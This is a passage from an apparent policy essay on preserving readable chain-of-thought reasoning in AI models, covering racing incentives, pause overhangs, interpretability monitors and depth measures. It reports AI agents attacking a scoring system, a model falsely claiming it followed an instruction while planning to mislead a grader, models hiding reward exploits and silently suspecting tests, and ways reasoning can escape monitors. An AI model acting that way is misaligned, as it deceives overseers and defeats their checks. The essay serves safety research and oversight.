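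In this game, a company gains from going opaque if the competitive advantage outweighs the harm to itself. It ignores the equal harm to its rival, and would also ignore any harm to the public. Delaney and colleagues describe the same problem, in which everyone might benefit if developers kept monitorable architectures, but each developer might abandon them for fear of losing to the others. A higher monitorability tax worsens the problem by making the competitive advantage more valuable.

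If a lead is worth only 1 point, neither company wants to go opaque first, and both can stay readable indefinitely as long as each believes the other will. But if A wrongly believes that B has already switched, A expects −5 from staying readable and −4 from going opaque, so it switches. B then sees that A has switched and does the same.

A doesn't need to be sure that B has switched. If A gives this a probability of q, it expects −5q from staying readable and −1 − 3q from going opaque, so going opaque is better once q is above one half. A rumour that A thinks is more likely true than false is therefore enough to end an arrangement that both companies wanted to keep.

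Pachocki seems to have had this in mind in September, when he responded to the first report about Astra's looping by saying how deep the model was. His statement could calm rivals only if they believed him. Redwood Research has proposed that companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, which would be easier to trust than a post by a rival's chief scientist. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies report five indicators, including relevant details of a model's architecture, and points out that at least one leading developer has already disclosed each of them.

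Defenders of readable models also argue that an opaque model is a worse product, because its developer has more trouble finding out why it failed and customers may not trust it with important work. In the first version of the game, if these problems lower a company's payoff by more than 1 point whenever it goes opaque, staying readable becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. In the second version, the same loss would make a false rumour harmless.

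This argument is fairly strong when a developer uses a model for its own research, because the developer suffers if the model sabotages its code. It is weaker for models the developer sells. OpenAI hides raw chains of thought from its users, so customers can't easily compare how readable two products' reasoning is. If monitors missed a failure, much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer, possibly long after the sale. Developers adopted written reasoning because it improved their models, and they could drop it if another method worked better.

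### When a temporary restriction ends

Delaney worries that if companies agree to keep their models' reasoning readable and the agreement breaks down a few years later, they would rush to apply huge amounts of computing power to the newly permitted designs. He thinks this could cause a sudden and very dangerous jump in capability. He was undecided whether this risk outweighed the benefit of a few more years of readable reasoning, but he leaned towards preserving readability.

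The size of the jump depends on how much better the forbidden designs are. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware and better methods together normally increase the industry's effective computing power tenfold each year. A design that is k times as efficient is then worth log₁₀ k years of ordinary progress. If ordinary progress adds 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the effects would be as follows.

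| Efficiency gain | Equivalent ordinary progress | Jump in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | About 2 months | 2 |
| 3 times | Nearly 6 months | 7 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 15 |

The first row counts all of Loopie's extra computation as a gain in efficiency, which probably overstates the gain. Two months of progress would be hard to notice, since Epoch's uncertainty about a single model's score can span six points. A tenfold gain would be dangerous because it would add a year of progress just as developers lost the ability to read their models' reasoning.

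A restriction on designs also leaves less computing power unused than a pause on all large training runs would, because companies would keep using their chips to train readable models. When the restriction ended, they would have to move those chips to new designs and would probably run into the kind of instability that made Zhu and colleagues cut Ouro's loops from eight to four. This should spread the jump in capability over months of training, giving governments and other companies time to respond if they knew about it.

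A company might take a faster route by training a looped model that can use many loops but running it with only a few while the restriction lasts. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 essay, quotes Ryan Greenblatt's worry that Astra might be such a model, with the number of loops set low for now but easy to raise. Once the restriction ended, or competition became fierce enough, the company could raise the number without training a new model.

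The published results suggest that increasing the number of loops would soon stop helping. Chen and colleagues' model scored 36.6 across 14 benchmarks with one loop, 43.0 with two, 46.0 with three, 46.7 with four and 46.9 with five. *Parcae* (2026), another study of looped models, also found that the benefit of adding loops after training levels off. A frontier model might behave differently, especially if its developer had trained it to use many loops.

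Monitoring could suffer before benchmark scores rise much. The September essay cites a rough estimate that adding 30% more layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing anything down. Its author has little confidence in that figure and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. The essay also reports Joey Yudelson's estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test. Both estimates are very uncertain, but a small rise in benchmark scores could still hide a large increase in what a model can do without writing it down, so anyone lifting a restriction should measure both.

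### Overhang after a general pause

A pause on all frontier development could create an overhang, a buildup of unused capability that companies could release suddenly when the pause ended. During the pause, chip makers might keep producing chips and researchers might keep finding better training methods, while no company was allowed to combine them in a larger model.

Overhang was one of the main subjects of a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. Nora Belrose, who worked on interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make a later, very fast rise in capability more likely, and that such a rise could concentrate immense power in a few AI systems. She also expected a pause to hold back alignment research and push capabilities research underground or into countries with looser rules.

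In the earlier worked example with only a capability limit, a six-month pause at the start raises research output from 0.96 units to 1.46. An overhang could remove much of that gain. If it causes progress to run at 30 points a year after the pause, the remaining readable period yields only 14.43/30 = 0.48 units. Adding the 0.5 units from the pause gives 0.98, barely more than with no pause. If progress rises only to 20 points a year, the total is 1.22, and about half of the gain remains.

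If the pause instead comes just before the readable period ends, researchers produce 1.96 units. A later burst of progress from the overhang can't reduce that total, because the readable period would already be over. But people would then face the burst without being able to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

Supporters of a pause answer that companies would have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't train larger models, so some of the hardware would never exist. They also argue that companies would need time to build up to much larger training runs, and that governments could prevent much of the jump by lifting a pause in stages and testing the models at each stage. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim defended an international system of rules rather than a simple stop with a fixed end date.

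A pause that ends only when governments agree that AI has become safe enough might never end. Matthew Barnett raised this concern in the same debate. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he argued that a very long pause could have serious drawbacks. Someone who takes both warnings seriously would want a pause to end on conditions developers can meet, with an agreed limit on how fast capability may rise afterwards.

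A company that stops training larger models can now have its existing ones search for better training methods, so its stock of unused ideas may grow faster than it would have in 2023. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would reduce this overhang but not prevent it, because older models could still do capabilities research.

### When a careful developer loses its lead

A company that slows down alone may fall behind others that take fewer precautions. Its safety methods would then no longer protect the most capable models, and governments might pay less attention to its warnings. This is a serious objection to slowing alone, though the size of the risk depends on how long the company slows and how far ahead it is.

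Epoch AI estimates an 8-point gap between leading closed models and freely downloadable ones. If a leading closed developer stopped completely and the others continued at 15 points a year, freely downloadable models would catch up with it in a little over six months. A six-week stop would reduce its lead by less than 2 points. However, a company's closest rivals are probably other closed developers, and some may be only weeks behind.

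These figures assume that the rivals' speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If rivals learn from the leader's published methods or train on its models' answers, they will slow down somewhat when the leader does. But they could also speed up, because investors and researchers may move to whichever company is still making progress.

Supporters of a short pause reply that a lead is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. In his Astral Codex Ten summary of the 2023 debate, Scott Alexander described a "surgical pause", in which leading developers save their lead for when extra time would help most. This resembles the late pause in the earlier calculation, and in both cases it is hard to know when to stop.

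A developer that keeps its lead by adopting a model whose reasoning it can't read gives up one of the precautions that made its lead good for safety. The objection is therefore strongest against a long general slowdown by one company, and weaker against a refusal to adopt opaque designs, as long as readable models perform about as well.

### Work moving to less careful developers

Belrose thought that a pause in some countries would encourage others to attract AI companies and researchers, and that people running illegal projects would care less about safety than those running legal ones. A partial pause could then reduce AI development while making the remaining work more dangerous. Such a pause might also become harder to enforce as computing power became cheaper.

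The best reply is that the largest training runs are hard to hide or move, because they need many advanced chips, which few companies make, and data centres that use a lot of electricity. A company can't move that computing power to another country as easily as a researcher can take an idea there. The objection is therefore weaker for frontier models than for small ones, and weaker still if the countries that control the chip supply join the pause.

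That reply holds for less time when other developers are close behind the frontier. Freely downloadable models are only about four months behind, so a year-long national pause could leave foreign or less restricted developers with the most capable models. Anyone can also modify a downloadable model, so a rule that binds only its original developer would not keep its reasoning readable.

But developers outside the leading American companies won't necessarily choose opaque designs. DeepSeek, for example, chose to make R1's reasoning more readable. If readable reasoning is useful to customers and has few drawbacks, some developers will keep it even where no law requires it.

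How much work moves abroad will also depend on what governments forbid. A halt to all frontier training would give companies and researchers a strong reason to leave, but a ban on opaque designs would give them little reason as long as looping saves them almost nothing. If neuralese became ten times as efficient, they would have a strong reason to leave under that ban too, and countries would need an agreement with foreign developers before neuralese became that efficient.

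## The case for using the window quickly

If developers and governments can't agree to slow down, or decide that the drawbacks of slowing are too great, they can still try to make better use of the readable period before it ends. People who recommend this may mean any of three policies. The first is to put more people and computing power into safety research without changing the pace of capabilities development. The second is to keep advancing capabilities, on the grounds that safety researchers need the strongest models both to study and to use in their work. The boldest is to speed up AI that reasons in text, so that it reaches dangerous levels of capability before AI that reasons opaquely does.

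These policies carry very different risks. Expanding safety research increases output no matter what ends the window, as the earlier calculation showed. Keeping capabilities moving helps only if a deadline is near and stronger models make research much more productive. Whether speeding up readable AI helps depends on which design arrives first.

### What investigators learned from reasoning

The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face is the best recent example of what readable reasoning makes possible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days working at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought, and an archive of the agents' messages to one another.

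OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Ordinary logs could have answered some of them, such as which models took part and what happened in what order. Others concerned the agents' reasoning and whether they had tried to conceal anything.

The CoT was most useful for establishing motives. The investigators had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 expressed interest in the program that scored their test. This was the main motive for roughly 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Someone reading only a log of the agents' actions could easily have concluded that they were just stealing answers. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

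The CoT also contained actions the agents considered but did not take. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had thought about alerting a human or reporting the attack to anyone outside. None of them did, so a log of actions would not have distinguished them from the rest.

Knowing the agents' motives also helped the investigators assess concealment. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to hide from people. A developer would probably respond differently to an agent that wants to fool a scoring program than to one that wants to deceive its overseers, even if both take the same steps.

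Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half of what they did without the chain of thought. That is only a guess, but OpenAI could measure how much the chain of thought helped by giving a second team the same records without it.

Some evidence would have survived, because the agents wrote to one another in text, and Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing those messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Mallen warned that groups of agents capable of long private reasoning might also communicate in neuralese, because it is more efficient. Investigators would then lose access to both the agents' reasoning and their messages.

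The agents' candour may also be temporary. They were very interested in altering other parts of their transcripts but didn't seem interested in altering their chain of thought, and one wrote that its thoughts weren't necessarily logged. Future models may learn from their training data that investigators read such reasoning. This is a good reason to study existing records now and collect more while models still write so openly.

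### Turning internal numbers into sentences

Researchers can also use the readable period to build tools that don't depend on the CoT. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for describing a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) in plain language.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. If its attempt is ĥ(z), training tries to reduce the average squared error:

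L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours more informative ones. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

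This formula rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both on text summaries written by another Claude model. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text while their scores rose. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so there was little sign of a private code.

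Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and then found questions that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language.

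In another case, Claude Mythos Preview ignored an instruction not to use macros (shortcuts in a program) and added a line to its answer claiming that it had used none. According to the NLA, the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader. This thinking did not appear in the text it wrote, so a monitor that read only the text could have missed it. Tools like the NLA are therefore useful even while models still reason readably.

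### Checking internal monitors against text

NLA descriptions also sometimes mention things that appear nowhere in the text the model was processing, such as a historical king. The researchers discovered this by comparing the descriptions with that text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens.

Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and found them in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned suspicion in its text.

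In a blackmail test, by contrast, the model voiced its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers had examined only 50 random tokens from each response, out of thousands. If the suspicion shows up in 1% of a response's activations, the chance that 50 random tokens all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 5%, the chance falls to about 8%.

Without the model's own remarks, the researchers might not have known that the NLA was missing so much. This is a strong reason to test internal monitors while the chain of thought is still informative. A developer that waits until it needs an internal monitor to replace the chain of thought will have fewer ways to check whether the monitor works.

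The same applies to linear probes, which are simpler monitors. A probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. This takes so little computation that a probe might be practical to run at every token. To train one, a developer needs activations with and without the target behaviour, and readable reasoning can supply these examples. For instance, the developer could collect activations from cases where a model wrote that it would cheat and from cases where it solved the problem honestly.

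A probe trained this way might learn to recognise a model writing about cheating and miss one that cheats silently. Developers can reduce this risk by using tasks whose outcome shows whether the model cheated, such as the impossible coding problems described earlier. If a probe catches silent cheating on those tasks, it is more likely to work when the CoT becomes less informative.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used checks that didn't require the model to write down its suspicions. They adjusted the model's activations to make it more or less suspicious, and the NLA's measurements moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same, although several differences were too small to distinguish from noise. A developer could run similar checks on an opaque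 model, which would show whether a monitor responds to changes in suspicion but not how much suspicion it misses.

### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, introduces the Jacobian lens, another way to study reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The technique identifies what the model is poised to put into words at any point in its processing. In mathematics, a Jacobian records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

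The representations that the lens identifies make up what the paper calls the J-space. A model can report what is in this space, hold something there when asked, and use it for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, Claude can use that same representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

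The comparison is to theories of the human brain in which a small part of its activity is available for speech and deliberate thought. The finding doesn't depend on Claude being conscious, and according to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, it doesn't show whether Claude has experiences. The explainer also reproduces a small example on an open model, so at least some of this research doesn't require access to a leading company's systems.

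The J-space matters for monitoring because models such as GPT-6 Astra can do more reasoning without writing it down. If that unwritten reasoning has to use representations close to words, a monitor could read some of what is missing from the chain of thought. But most of what a model does doesn't involve the J-space, and a simple harmful action might not need it.

### Which findings would carry over

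None of these methods needs to read the CoT when it runs, but they still might not work on an opaque model. Different kinds of research are also limited by different things.

| Research | Does it need stronger models? | What limits it most | Should it hold for opaque models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating incidents through the CoT | No | Access to records, and people to check AI summaries | The facts found would hold, but the method would not work |
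| Using the CoT to test training methods | Yes, to learn about new capabilities | Elapsed time for repeated training runs | Partly, since new failures might go unseen |
| NLAs | No, they also work on open models | Computing power | Possibly |
| Linear probes | No, but new models need new probes | Reliable examples | Possibly, if tested on silent behaviour |
| J-space research | No, at least for simple experiments | Skilled researchers | Only if opaque reasoning still uses representations close to words |
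| Automated safety research | Probably | People to check the results | Depends on what the research produces |

A modestly looped model should be easier to monitor than a neuralese model. It still writes tokens, and researchers can examine its activations after each loop, whereas a neuralese model might carry a plan through thousands of steps before it writes anything.

Such a model could develop concepts that have no equivalent in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about NLAs. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe that trigger, even when other interpretability methods can detect it. The J-space could have the same limit, because researchers find it by looking for what a model is ready to output in words.

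The compute required is another problem. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to examine every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Most transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were far longer, often many millions of tokens. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had only a million tokens, describing every token would take about 650 billion tokens. Investigators could first use probes, which need little compute, to find suspicious passages, but they would miss any passage the probes didn't flag.

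Training is more affordable. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 advanced chips. A well-funded university could do that, and the researchers have released their code. An NLA also seems to transfer fairly well between versions of a model that share the same base, though the researchers didn't study this carefully.

Researchers can test whether these tools carry over without waiting for a frontier neuralese model. Coconut, the small continuous-thought model described earlier, was trained in stages that replaced its written reasoning steps with vectors. A team could do the same with a larger open model and train an NLA before removing the text. At each stage, it could compare the NLA's descriptions with the steps the model had previously written for the same problems. If the descriptions stayed accurate, developers would have some reason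 to trust the method after the window closes. If they became vague or false, developers would know that a replacement for readable reasoning was further away. The experiment would need people and computing power but no improvement in frontier capabilities.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

A safety researcher who wants AI capabilities to keep advancing could cite the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with many subagents working under them. They used about $400,000 worth of access, which OpenAI provided for free. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI help.

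They also say the help was often unreliable. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The agents also made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often accepted an attacking agent's own view of what it was doing. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

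A stronger model might well do better. But Sol had taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught it. If future assistants also write down less of their reasoning, people will have more trouble checking their work, and some of the extra output will be worth less.

Suppose a new model produces twice as much analysis as the old one, but the share researchers can verify falls by half. The amount of research they can rely on hasn't changed. In the earlier formula, p should count only research people can trust, so it may rise much more slowly than model capability.

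Better tools can also help without a better model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent, always run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate why another model misbehaved. That model's designers had trained it to exploit known errors in a system for scoring answers and to hide that it was doing so. With an NLA, the agent could find the cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older interpretability tool, didn't reliably help. But when the agent could search only the early training data, which included documents describing the scoring errors, an ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

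Stronger models are also worth studying, since weak ones reveal little about long deceptive plans. But researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models. They could use them to study four questions that OpenAI and the investigators excluded from their agreement: how the agents' behaviour arose in training, how developers could correct it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

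The evidence is therefore stronger for studying current models more intensively than for building better ones sooner. That could change if AI assistants become reliable enough for people to accept their results without redoing much of the work, and if researchers run out of important questions about current models.

### Getting readable AI first

The argument for speeding up readable AI goes back to a 2023 debate about agents built by connecting language models to tools and to software that broke a task into steps. Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, argued that faster progress on these agents was probably neutral for safety and might even be good.

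One of Christiano's reasons was that people could understand the steps of such a system and the messages passed between them. A developer could get the same capability from a larger model that did more of the work internally, but that model would be harder to supervise. Christiano also made another form of the overhang argument: he thought that low investment in agents was leaving easy improvements for companies to make later, all at once.

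He mainly wanted researchers to share what they learned about the abilities and limits of AI systems, even if this attracted more investment. His claim about agents explained why that side effect worried him less. He wasn't proposing to make AI safer by speeding up its development, though others might use his argument to support such a policy.

A critic in the online discussion doubted that AI would develop through systems that split tasks into understandable pieces. He expected more reinforcement learning on whole, complicated tasks, in which a model learns whatever gets results. Others at the time made a similar distinction and thought agents would be safer if their abilities came from the surrounding software rather than from further training of the model.

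Events since then partly support each side. Developers turned to reinforcement learning, as the critic expected, and today's agents get much of their ability from it. But the models learned to reason mostly in ordinary language, which gave developers much of the visibility that Christiano hoped for. The Hugging Face investigators could read the reasoning of hundreds of agents. Those agents also show that an AI with readable reasoning can cause serious harm before anyone reads it.

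Astra's decline in monitorability weakens the argument. Agents were attractive partly because they could become more capable without doing more of their thinking internally. If OpenAI is right that general gains in capability caused most of the decline, faster progress on readable models will eventually make them less readable. If the cause was architecture or training, a developer could still advance quickly while avoiding the changes that reduce monitorability.

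For the policy to work, a readable design would have to reach a dangerous level of capability before an opaque one. Suppose the opaque design would get there in 20 months and the readable one in 24. If developers sped up the readable design by six months, it would get there two months before the opaque one. The first dangerous systems would then be readable, but everyone would have two months less to prepare for them. If the extra effort also brought the opaque design forward by two months or more, the readable design would not get there first.

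Companies could easily switch from readable to opaque designs, because they can use the same chips and many of the same training methods for both. Coconut's training also started from written reasoning before moving to reasoning without text, so better readable models may help developers build opaque ones. Developing readable models first therefore does little good unless companies have a reason to keep using them.

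### A safeguard that will not last

Researchers who favour moving quickly usually expect the chain of thought to become less useful whatever developers do. After the first report about Astra's architecture, several of them argued about what this decline would imply.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said the effort to protect the chain of thought had been worthwhile, but he opposed making readable reasoning a principle for the whole industry. He thought strategies that depended on it would eventually fail, and that work on making models understandable should go far beyond it. When Yo Shavit replied that readable reasoning was still useful, Achiam answered that it had been an unsound basis for safety from the start.

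Shavit disagreed, because researchers have developed ways to measure how well CoT monitoring works and how far developers can rely on it. Much of that research came from OpenAI. Achiam is right that nobody should build a permanent safety strategy on the CoT. But a developer can use a temporary safeguard responsibly if it keeps measuring how well the safeguard works and acts on the results. OpenAI's tests of Astra detected the decline, which supports Shavit's view.

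The OpenAI employee roon agreed with Achiam, but said the CoT would break "in the future, not now". He considers the CoT a by-product of current training methods. He thinks developers should preserve monitorability by whatever method works best, which he expects to be interpretability. He also pointed out that models already do a lot of computation in their layers, and do more with each generation.

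Ryan Greenblatt was uneasy about depending on one AI system to decode the internal numbers of another. An NLA is such a decoder, and it sometimes invents its evidence. The chain of thought (CoT) is also flawed, but models still need it for hard problems and write it in something close to ordinary language.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected more strongly. He rejected the claims that interpretability will make the CoT unnecessary and that the CoT is already useless. He called the CoT the best current tool for safety and interpretability, and said that losing it would be "a major tragedy". His view carries particular weight because his own field is supposed to replace the CoT. He wasn't very worried about a model with twice the effective depth of GPT-4, but he was worried that companies would keep adding loops.

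Some of this disagreement comes from confusing the claim that the CoT will not last with the claim that it is not worth protecting. Many people on both sides accept the first claim, which is a forecast. Whether the CoT is worth protecting depends on what developers can do with the extra time and what they have to give up for it. Another six months would let them investigate more incidents and test more internal monitors against written reasoning, even if the CoT became useless immediately afterwards.

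Achiam's more serious concern is that a safeguard can make people complacent. If an industry standard covered only the CoT, companies might meet it and neglect everything else. The researcher Charles Foster pointed out that people who want to rely on methods that read a model's internals must help develop them, prove that they work and make them usable at scale. Most of that work is easier while researchers can still use the CoT to catch a tool's mistakes, so protecting the CoT and preparing for its loss support each other.

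By September 2027, developers should be able to check roon's prediction that interpretability monitors will match CoT monitors within a year. But Greenblatt warned that interpretability monitors could match them simply because the CoT had lost its value. A more informative test would compare new interpretability monitors with what CoT monitors achieved on GPT-5.6 Sol, before monitorability fell.

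## Restricting opaque designs while speeding up safety research

Slowing AI development doesn't have to conflict with making faster use of the readable period, because governments and companies can hold back technologies that add danger while speeding up those that reduce it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought people probably couldn't permanently prevent a feasible and profitable technology, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In his example, defences against dangerous nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers can attack with it.

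Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for policy in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). One technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, protecting people from it, or replacing it with similar benefits and less risk, as low-carbon energy does for coal.

Here the risky technology is an architecture that reasons at length without text. A capable model that writes out its reasoning could replace it, and interpretability methods, which read a model's internal numbers, could make opaque models safer. A policy based on this principle would restrict opaque designs, make readable ones cheaper and fund interpretability, without deliberately slowing anything else.

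### Whether cheaper readable reasoning backfires

In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, Delaney asks technical researchers to make readable reasoning models cheaper and easier to train. One objection is that this would speed up AI in general, because a company that pays half as much per token of reasoning can let its models think for twice as long on the same budget.

In the earlier calculation, the objection succeeds if the window closes at a fixed capability level. Suppose cheaper readable reasoning speeds up progress from 15 to 18 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the window closes at a level 10 points away, research output falls from 0.96 units to 0.80. But if developers would have switched to an opaque design after a year, and cheaper readable reasoning leads them to wait another six months, output rises from 1.76 units to 4.41.

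The effect of an improvement also depends on whether it helps opaque designs. Suppose a readable model costs three times as much as an equally good opaque one. Research that halves both costs speeds up AI development in general and leaves the ratio at three, while research that halves only the readable model's cost lowers the ratio to 1.5, well below the threefold gap at which Delaney guessed companies would switch.

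The safest research makes reasoning easier to read without making it more powerful. Delaney mentions paraphrasing a model's chain of thought (CoT) during training, so that the model can't learn to rely on phrases like "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Redwood Research also considers paraphrasing during use. This would take a lot of compute, because the model would have to reprocess the rewritten text each time, but a developer might do it for a model it trusts to monitor others.

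The objection is therefore a good reason not to subsidise AI reasoning in general. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make reasoning cheaper, so public money would do more good if spent on readability, which companies have less reason to fund.

### Counting the steps between words

A restriction has to define what it forbids. A list of banned architectures would soon be out of date, and engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a more general measure.

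They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so they use the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute f, of the longest path in the circuit.

Without the size limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow. The researchers then mark some points in the computation as interpretable, such as the tokens a model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the points before it. In an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of the computation that produces a single token.

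The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights at the same time (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps), and replaces a negative sum with zero (one step), for a total of four. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add, so the depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

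Now suppose the network runs its second hidden layer r times. Its depth becomes

2 + 4r + 3,

which is 21 with four loops and 133 with 32. The number of weights stays the same.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with 26 layers, has a depth of at most 4,490. They could give only an upper bound because finding the shallowest possible circuit is too hard. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. They also released a program that estimates the depth from a model's code in seconds, though its estimates are about 28% higher than their hand calculations.

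If a model feeds vectors back to itself in place of written reasoning, its depth grows in proportion to the number of these steps. If it keeps a memory of vectors from one task to the next, its size and text length no longer limit its depth, because each task can add more hidden computation to what earlier tasks stored.

### What counts as text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave users to decide which points are interpretable. Redwood proposes a stricter rule, under which a model's output counts as text only if the model learned to produce it from material that humans understand, such as prose or computer code. Developers must not have added new kinds of output later, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. Redwood calls the resulting measure natural-language-rooted separated depth, or NLS depth.

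Under this rule, Coconut's continuous thoughts don't count as text, and neither do extra tokens that a model invents for its own reasoning. The rule also closes the loophole of using a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's vectors into paragraphs and back into vectors at every step. Those paragraphs might look like ordinary reasoning, but training would have rewarded how accurately they stored the vectors.

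Even a garbled chain of thought counts as text. Redwood chose this rule so that a developer could calculate a model's NLS depth before training, when nobody knows how readable its reasoning will be. A model can therefore have a low NLS depth and still be very hard to monitor.

Redwood also counts operations more generously, so its figure for Gemma 3 1B is lower. Of the 26 layers, 22 look back over a short stretch of text and take 73 operations each. The other four can look at the whole text and take 79 each. Choosing the token takes another 32:

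22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

If the model ran all its layers k times before each token, its depth would be 1,922k + 32.

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| As released | 1,954 |
| All layers run 4 times | 7,720 |
| All layers run 32 times | 61,536 |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors | About 1.9 million |

According to Redwood, no open model that writes out its reasoning has an NLS depth above 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and depth keeps rising with roughly the eighth root of compute, the depth of ordinary transformers will grow by about 22% a year. A limit on depth could therefore leave ordinary transformers plenty of room to grow while excluding long reasoning in vectors.

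The measure sometimes overstates how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 of its depth from a procedure that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. The procedure uses nothing the model has learned, so it couldn't conceal a plan. Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition and thinks companies could easily justify an exception. A regulator would still need a way to judge requests for exceptions, some of which would be less clear.

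### How deep is too deep

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a model should count as relying mainly on text if every chain of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through tokens that are mostly words or parts of words. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites his estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, performs about 400 serial operations per token. At that rate, GPT-3 could loop 250 times before reaching the limit.

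The answer changes completely in Redwood's units. Its approximate formula for a standard transformer is

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens, which gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. It could loop only 12 times before passing 100,000. Anyone who writes a threshold into a rule also has to specify how to count.

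Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has a more fundamental objection. He has asked experts in circuit complexity about such arguments, and so far they agree that a depth limit achieves little unless it is very low. He calls the limit "a fake bound" if a model can go through hundreds of steps between tokens. The September essay assumes he means hundreds of layers, since today's models already perform more than a hundred operations per token.

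Shallow circuits can do a lot. For example, the depth needed to multiply two numbers grows only with the logarithm of their length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if widely believed conjectures are true, some planning problems can't be solved at such low depth. But these results describe how the required depth grows as problems get larger, so we can't use them to work out whether a plan to deceive a developer takes 2,000 operations or 200,000.

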